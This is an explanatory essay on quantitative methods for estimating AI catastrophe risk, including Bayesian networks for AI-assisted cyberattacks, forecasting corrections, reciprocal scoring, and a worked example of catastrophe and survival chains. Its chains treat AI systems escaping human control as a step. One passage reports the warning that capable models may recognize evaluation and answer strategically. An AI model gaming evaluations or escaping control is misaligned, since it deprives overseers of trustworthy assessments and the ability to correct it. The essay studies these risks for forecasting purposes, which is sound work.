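A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. It can include several routes to the same event, or one cause that affects several events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the annual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

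They divide the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers using increasingly capable AI systems. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal gang is to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular programming task is the hardest one its AI can do.

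The network combines routes and steps by ordinary probability rules. If an attacker can get into a system by tricking an employee, with a 30% chance, or by exploiting a software flaw, with an independent 20% chance, the chance of getting in is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

or 44%. If the attacker must then run malicious code, with a 50% chance, the result is 22%.

Several of the rules for building the model protect against a product that is too low. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason that an earlier step already covers. They also avoid splitting a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than judging it whole. When the computer combines the estimates, it takes all the numbers in each run from the same expert, unlike Bates's first calculation from Carlsmith's steps, which mixed different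 people's answers.

The network includes no probability for routes that nobody thought of. Modellers call such a probability a leak, and it serves as a residual category. Murray and colleagues consider it important but set it to zero to keep the model simple. In the example, a 5% leak would raise the chance of getting in from 44% to 47%.

The expert estimates come from the IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) protocol. Experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the organizers combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range.

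Having experts answer alone first prevents one person's favourite story from shaping everyone's initial estimate, and having them think about the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. The discussion could still spread a vivid story through the group, or make everyone more cautious about every step. The process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one model.

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by asking a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, in a field with a long record of real attacks. Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

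### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray, September 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 experts. One of the participants' concerns was the dependence between steps, which most current models largely ignore. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Estimating all those relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes.

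Participants also doubted that finer detail is worthwhile when evidence is poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Many models cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so the report treats their totals as lower bounds, like Dung's lower bound. A lower bound can help people compare precautions, but it can't show that a risk is acceptably small.

The report suggests testing individual parts of a model, since there are no past AI catastrophes to check the whole model against. For instance, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task and compare the result with the experts' estimate. The report also recommends building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total risk but show that the same precaution would reduce it most. Such a shared result is weaker evidence if the same few scenarios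 shaped all the models.

### Correcting answers afterwards

Coherence adjustment makes inconsistent estimates satisfy the rules of probability while changing them as little as possible. The forecaster who gave AI catastrophe 8% overall also gave estimates for five mutually exclusive routes that added up to 15%. One version of the method minimizes the sum of the squared changes, so it divides the gap of seven percentage points equally among the six estimates. The overall estimate rises to about 9.2%, and each route's estimate falls by about 1.2 points.

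Making estimates consistent may make them less accurate. In the earlier example of random error, the true risk was 10%, the overall estimate was 14% and the total for ten separate routes was 59%. Coherence adjustment would raise the overall estimate to 18%, further from the truth. If listing the routes had reminded the forecaster of some they had overlooked, the same increase could be right. Researchers therefore need to know why the estimates differ before adjusting them.

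Recalibration uses past forecasts to undo a regular error. If events that someone gave a 14% chance happened only 10% of the time, a researcher can replace that person's future answers of 14% with 10%. Solving Costello and Watts's formula for the underlying probability gives one such correction:

P = (J − d) / (1 − 2d)

where J is the judged probability and d is the error rate.

| Judged probability | Corrected with d = 0.02 | With d = 0.04 | With d = 0.05 |
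|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.4% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| 6% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 0% | Below 0% |

Near the middle of the scale, the choice of error rate hardly matters, so forecasts there are little help in determining which rate is right. The choice changes the answer by a factor of nearly four when the judged probability is 6%, and it can produce an impossible result when the judged probability is 4%.

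Extremising pushes a group's average forecast away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is sensibly cautious, whereas someone with all of it could be more confident. A common formula raises the odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9). The Good Judgment Project extremised its combined forecasts, and Mellers and colleagues credit the project's statistical algorithms with making those forecasts more accurate.

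The same formula turns a 5% average for AI catastrophe into 0.3%. The result for a chain estimate also depends on when researchers apply the correction. Six steps of 80% each multiply to 26%. Extremising each step before multiplying raises the steps to 94% and the product to 70%, whereas extremising only the product lowers it to 11%. If people were too cautious about each step, correcting the steps makes sense, because the product is already too low and extremising it would lower it further.

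Researchers usually decide how strongly to extremise an average forecast, or move it further from 50%, by finding what would have made past forecasts most accurate. On short-range political questions, forecasters may each have noticed different news, which is a good reason to extremise. AI experts who have read the same surveys and scenarios have less separate evidence to combine, so their agreement on 5% doesn't justify lowering the estimate to 0.3%. If a story had led them all to overestimate the risk, extremising might happen to move their average in the right direction, but if they had all given the steps in a chain probabilities that were too low, it would make the error worse.

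Past forecasts also contain too few rare events to show how people misjudge them. If forecasters correctly gave 200 independent events a 1% chance each, there would still be a 13% chance that none of them happened. A record in which none happened would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasters should have said 0.1%.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which randomly divides skilled forecasters into teams and has each team predict the other's median estimate. If the teams can't communicate, their best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard even about questions that nobody will ever score against an actual outcome.

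In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

Reciprocal scoring works less well when the teams share a bias. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, but both teams have read the same takeover story and their medians are 12%. A forecaster who predicts 12% gets a perfect score, while one who discounts the story and answers 5% loses money. If everyone underestimates the probabilities of the steps in a chain, the payments reward an estimate that is too low. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

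Random assignment makes this harder to detect, because it gives both teams a similar mix of beliefs. Organizers could put sceptics on one team and worried experts on the other, but predicting the other team's answer would then test how well forecasters understand their opponents instead of being a search for the truth. The 2022 proposal would pair every long-range question about an event with a question about the other team's forecast. If a forecaster's two answers differ, organizers at least learn that the forecaster thinks the other team is wrong.

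Some scholars want scoring rules that punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe. They would rather forecasters report their honest probabilities and policymakers decide how cautious to be.

### Language models as simulated experts

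Human experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and averaged its answers. The model's estimates followed a pattern similar to that of one of two groups of human experts. Its estimates of how much AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers used one or the other of two similar tests to describe the same AI's abilities. These checks measure agreement and consistency, so they don't show that the estimates are accurate.

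Wording can change a model's advice even when the probabilities are the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven language models 240 high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a medical treatment. They worded each decision in different ways, for example with a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two versions in 32% of cases, but almost never switched directly from yes to no.

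In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational wording, the answers differed in 34.2% of cases. Stating both probabilities together reduced this to 6.7%, close to the 7.1% of cases in which the models changed their answers when shown the same wording again. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. Similarly, people benefit more from explaining a rival outcome than from being warned to be unbiased.

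The experiment supports stating both probabilities when asking a model for advice. It doesn't show that doing so improves estimates of an unknown probability, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the probabilities. They also tested only chances of success between 20% and 80%. The wording affected the models' risk ratings less as success became more likely. The average difference on a five-point scale fell from 0.54 points at 20% to 0.11 at 80%. Many forecasters put the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe above 80%, so the benefit could be smaller for those estimates.

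A model's probability estimates can also change when a question mentions how bad different mistakes would be. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had six small models estimate probabilities such as a student's chance of dropping out of university. In a separate conversation, the models saw the same evidence, along with how bad it would be to give unnecessary support or fail to prevent a dropout. This added information matters for deciding whether to offer support, but it doesn't change how likely the student is to leave.

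The models shifted their probabilities anyway, and sometimes chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just given. Training them to keep to their original estimates made them more consistent. But the training did not use what had happened to the students, so it could not directly make the estimates more accurate. Larger models appear to be more coherent. The probability of AI catastrophe is also harder to separate from the stakes, because the event's description already makes clear how terrible it would be.

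One practical advantage of language models is that researchers can put each version of a question to a model in a new conversation, with no memory of the others, and see which wordings change the answer before paying human participants. Using a model's estimates as evidence about AI risk is harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models belong to the same class of systems whose risks they are estimating, and that more capable models may recognize that they are being evaluated and answer strategically.

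## A procedure that exposes both distortions, with a worked example

Jackson and colleagues note that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated, but that forecasters still have few systematic ways to assign them probabilities. The procedure proposed below combines several elicitation methods, so that one forecaster estimates the probability of the same event in different ways. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

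### The steps

1. Define the event, the date and the assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki would also have forecasters specify how people are using AI and what evidence supports the number. Extinction and mass death need separate questions, which is how Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team had handled them. Otherwise people who agree about AI may give different numbers because they have different outcomes in mind.
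2. Ask for a holistic estimate before showing any story. Baseball fans who had explained an Expos win could no longer report what they would have said without doing so.
3. Show a story of catastrophe and an equally detailed story of survival, in random order, and ask for the overall estimate again after each. Explaining a serious rival's win brought the fans' estimates back down. Forecasters also write down anything they learned, because new information can justify a change.
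4. Ask for a chain of steps towards catastrophe, then for the probability of other named routes and of "anything else". A chain alone leaves these out, and people tend to neglect whatever a list doesn't name.
5. Ask for a chain of what must go right for humanity to survive. A forecaster who is reluctant to call anything nearly certain will get too low a risk from the catastrophe chain and too high a risk from this one.
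6. Before each conditional answer in either chain, have the forecaster write what the earlier steps would have taught them. People revise their beliefs too little when they only imagine a surprising event.
7. Compare the results, revise them and report all the numbers, including the original ones. Readers who see only the final number can't tell how much it depended on the method.

### Choosing the steps in each chain

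The number of steps can largely determine the probability estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

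Soares tried the same test on himself. He had given Carlsmith's three-premise version a total of 77%, and his quick answers for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

He also wanted a survival chain to have its own list of requirements, instead of Carlsmith's premises reworded as defences. His example required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community that takes alignment seriously. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if AI arrived sooner but was easy to align. Forecasters should therefore ask of each requirement whether humanity could survive without it.

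Carlsmith also thought that a cause affecting several steps should become a step of its own. If Donald Trump's talent as a campaigner would carry him through every stage of a primary, a forecaster should estimate the chance that he has that talent, and then his chances with and without it.

Carlsmith's reasons for his fourth premise, that power-seeking AI systems cause over $1 trillion of damage, are a good model for the written notes. He argued that if the earlier premises were true, people would probably be building unsafe systems that were tempting to use, which made serious damage more likely. But he also expected smaller accidents first, so the premise would be true only if people had responded to them inadequately.

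### One forecaster's numbers

Suppose a forecaster called Ruth estimates the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of nearly all human influence over the future. Her holistic estimate is 8%.

She reads the takeover story first, and her estimate rises five points to 13%. When asked what she learned, she says she had never considered that an AI could hire people to do physical work for it. She adds one percentage point for routes that depend on this, which justifies raising her estimate only to about 9%. She gives no reason for the other four points. After she reads the survival story, her estimate falls to 9%.

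Ruth then estimates the chain towards catastrophe.

| Step | What the earlier steps would have taught her | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work | Nothing yet | 80% |
| Companies widely deploy systems whose goals conflict with human control | Progress didn't stall, so companies were probably in a hurry | 50% |
| Some of these systems escape human control | Testing missed the conflict, so it may have missed other problems | 40% |
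| People never regain control, and catastrophe follows | The systems outwitted their makers, but every government can now see the danger | 40% |

The result is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4%. She adds 1% for people deliberately causing a catastrophe with AI they control, 0.5% for a gradual surrender of decisions to AI, and 0.5% for anything else. The total is 8.4%, so close to her original 8% that she might be tempted to stop there.

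Her survival chain has three requirements:

- The leading developers keep control of their systems (90%).
- All other developers do too, or governments stop those that can't (95%).
- Nobody causes a catastrophe with AI they control, people don't gradually surrender all important decisions, and nothing else goes fatally wrong (90%).

If nobody ever builds such powerful AI, Ruth counts the first two requirements as met, so the chain covers the same futures as her other estimates. Multiplying gives

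0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77

This is a 77% chance of survival, and therefore a 23% chance of catastrophe.

### Locating the contradiction

Ruth could make the two results agree by adjusting either chain. Raising the catastrophe steps to 90%, 70%, 60% and 60% gives 23% before she adds other routes. Raising the survival requirements to 97%, 98% and 97% lowers the implied risk to 8%. None of these numbers looks absurd, so she can't tell from the arithmetic alone which chain to change.

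The 23% is the sum of three outcomes. In 10% of futures, the leading developers lose control. In another 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05), they keep control but another developer loses it. In a further 8.6% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1), the first two requirements hold but the third fails. Ruth can now compare both chains on the same events.

| Event | Catastrophe chain and other routes | Survival chain |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of a powerful AI system | 16% | 14.5% |
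| They never regain it, if they lose it | 40% | 100% |
| Catastrophe through loss of control | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Catastrophe by any other route | 2% | 8.6% |
| Total | 8.4% | 23% |

Ruth's two estimates of the chance of losing control nearly agree. Her totals still differ by roughly 15 percentage points. About 8 of those points arise because her survival chain counts every loss of control as a catastrophe, although she thinks people would have a 60% chance of recovering. The other routes to catastrophe account for the rest.

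Averaging 8.4% and 23% would give 15.7% and hide both problems. The average would partly rest on the assumption that nobody ever regains control, which Ruth doesn't believe, and she wouldn't notice that she had given two very different estimates for the other routes.

Applying her 40% to the survival chain lowers its figure for loss of control from 14.5% to 5.8%. To settle the other difference, she asks where the 2% and the 8.6% came from. She had chosen 2% quickly, as a small addition to the main chain. The 8.6% came from giving the third requirement 90%, the highest figure she felt comfortable giving. After reconsidering each route, she settles on 3% for deliberate misuse, 1% for a gradual surrender of decisions and 0.5% for anything else. The catastrophe side now totals 10.9% and the survival side 10.3%.

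The comparison could have raised her estimate much further. If she had decided that an AI able to escape its makers would probably also defeat attempts to recapture it, she might have changed the last step from 40% to 80%. The catastrophe side would then have totalled 17.3%.

Ruth reports 8% before the stories, 13% and 9% after them, 8.4% and 23% from the chains, and about 10–11% after revision, with her reasons for each change. A reader who thinks people couldn't regain control of such an AI can then replace her estimate for that step and recalculate.

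### Why the totals are not bounds

The 8.4% total could be too high or too low, so 8.4% and 23% are not necessarily the lowest and highest reasonable estimates. If Ruth's numbers for the four catastrophe steps were right, their product, 6.4%, would be a lower bound because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Adding 2% for those routes makes the total an estimate rather than a lower bound.

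A survival chain can give an upper or a lower bound on risk, depending on which requirements it lists. If meeting all of them guarantees survival, a catastrophe needs at least one to fail, so the implied risk is an upper bound. If each requirement is necessary for survival, any failure brings catastrophe, and the implied risk is a lower bound because something missing from the list could also go wrong. Meeting every requirement on Ruth's list guarantees survival, but people could also survive by regaining control after losing it, so her 23% would be an upper bound if her probabilities were right.

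Agreement between the chains doesn't prove they are accurate. Ruth's revised totals are close because she revised them together. Both chains also rely on her belief that people have roughly a 15% chance of losing control of a powerful AI. If the evidence supports 40%, both totals are far too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### The missing experiment

One person's answers can't show how large these distortions usually are. To measure them, researchers could randomly assign people to eight groups, covering every combination of three choices:

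- They read a takeover story in vivid or bare form.
- They estimate a chain of three or six steps.
- The chain lists steps towards catastrophe or requirements for survival.

Participants in the first eight groups would give an overall estimate after reading and before starting the chain. They would not give one before reading, because people tend to repeat their first number. A ninth group would read nothing and give only an overall estimate.

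The vivid and bare versions must contain the same events. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a system for their story experiments in which separate AI agents begin a scenario, predict its consequences and turn them into a narrative. Researchers could use the predicted consequences as the bare version and the narrative as the vivid one. They would need to turn off the feature that tailors each story to the reader, or participants in the same group would read about different events.

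The six-step chain should split each step of the three-step chain in two, so that both describe the same outcome. The catastrophe and survival lists will cover somewhat different things, so a gap between their totals isn't necessarily an error. Comparing the three-step and six-step estimates within each list is cleaner.

| Cause | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Vivid detail inflates estimates | Higher overall estimates after the vivid version than after the bare one |
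| People underrate likely steps | Six steps give a lower risk than three in the catastrophe chain, but a higher risk in the survival chain |
| Vivid detail also affects the chains | Higher risk from both chains after the vivid version |
| No distortion | No difference between vivid and bare versions, or between three and six steps |

The reversal in the second row would be the strongest evidence that splitting steps distorts estimates, because if a longer list only made people think harder and worry more, their risk estimates would rise in both chains.

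Detecting a small effect would require a large study. Suppose the totals from people's chains typically differ by a factor of about 4.5. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 75 people for each length of chain to have an 80% chance of detecting that six steps halve the estimate. Costello and Watts's formula for random error, with an error rate of 0.05, predicts a reduction of only 18% when three steps of 40% each are split into six. Detecting that would take about 900 people for each length, or 3,600 for both lengths of the catastrophe and survival chains.

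### Adding questions with known outcomes

Even a clear difference between groups wouldn't show which group was more accurate, so participants should also answer questions in the same formats about events whose outcomes will be known within a year. One question might be whether a government will order an AI company to withdraw a model after a security breach. It could be split into three steps: an AI agent causes a serious breach, the government opens an investigation, and the investigation leads to the order.

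Suppose there are 40 such questions, and the average forecast is 31% after vivid stories and 22% after bare ones. If eight of the events happen, or 20%, the bare version was closer. If 12 happen, or 30%, the vivid version was closer, perhaps because it reminded people of possibilities they had overlooked. Forty questions may be too few to tell which version is more accurate, because if the events are independent and each has a 20% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 20% by about six points through luck.

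Choosing the questions also involves a compromise between how informative an event would be and how likely it is. Karger and colleagues suggest looking for early warning signs that are closely related to the long-run risk but not to one another, and warn that the most informative events are often too unlikely to be useful. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but it almost certainly won't happen soon. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change that risk. Questions about AI have the same problem, so a format that improves forecasts of ordinary breaches may not improve forecasts of catastrophe.

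### Costs and a shorter version

The full procedure would probably take each forecaster several hours, including time to read two stories and write notes for every conditional answer. Karger and colleagues expect that building trees of conditional questions and having to work alone before joining a group will both severely test forecasters' patience. Tired forecasters may copy earlier answers or give every step the same number. Organizers could spread the work over two days and randomize which chain comes first, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same one.

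The organizers also need to be able to write a survival story that worried readers find believable and a takeover story that sceptics take seriously. Forecasters need to understand conditional probability and know enough about AI to judge what they would learn if each earlier step happened. A poorly written pair of stories could introduce a new bias, which would affect every estimate except the holistic one made before forecasters read the stories.

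A survey could use a ten-minute version without stories:

1. Define the event and date, and ask for a holistic estimate.
2. Randomly give half the respondents a three-step catastrophe chain with a question about other routes, and the other half a three-part survival chain.
3. Before the last step, ask for one sentence on what the earlier steps would have taught them.
4. Show respondents their holistic estimate beside the result of their chain, and ask for a final estimate and a reason for any change.

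Respondents should type a number instead of choosing a range. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before the talk was "40–60%", which could mean slightly unlikely or slightly likely. Researchers should multiply each person's answers together before averaging across people. They should also publish the holistic estimates and chain results along with the final numbers.

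The short version can reveal a conflict between a person's holistic estimate and the estimate from their chain. But each respondent sees only one chain. Someone like Ruth who received the catastrophe chain would get 8% and 8.4%, and would finish the survey without discovering that she could also arrive at 23%.
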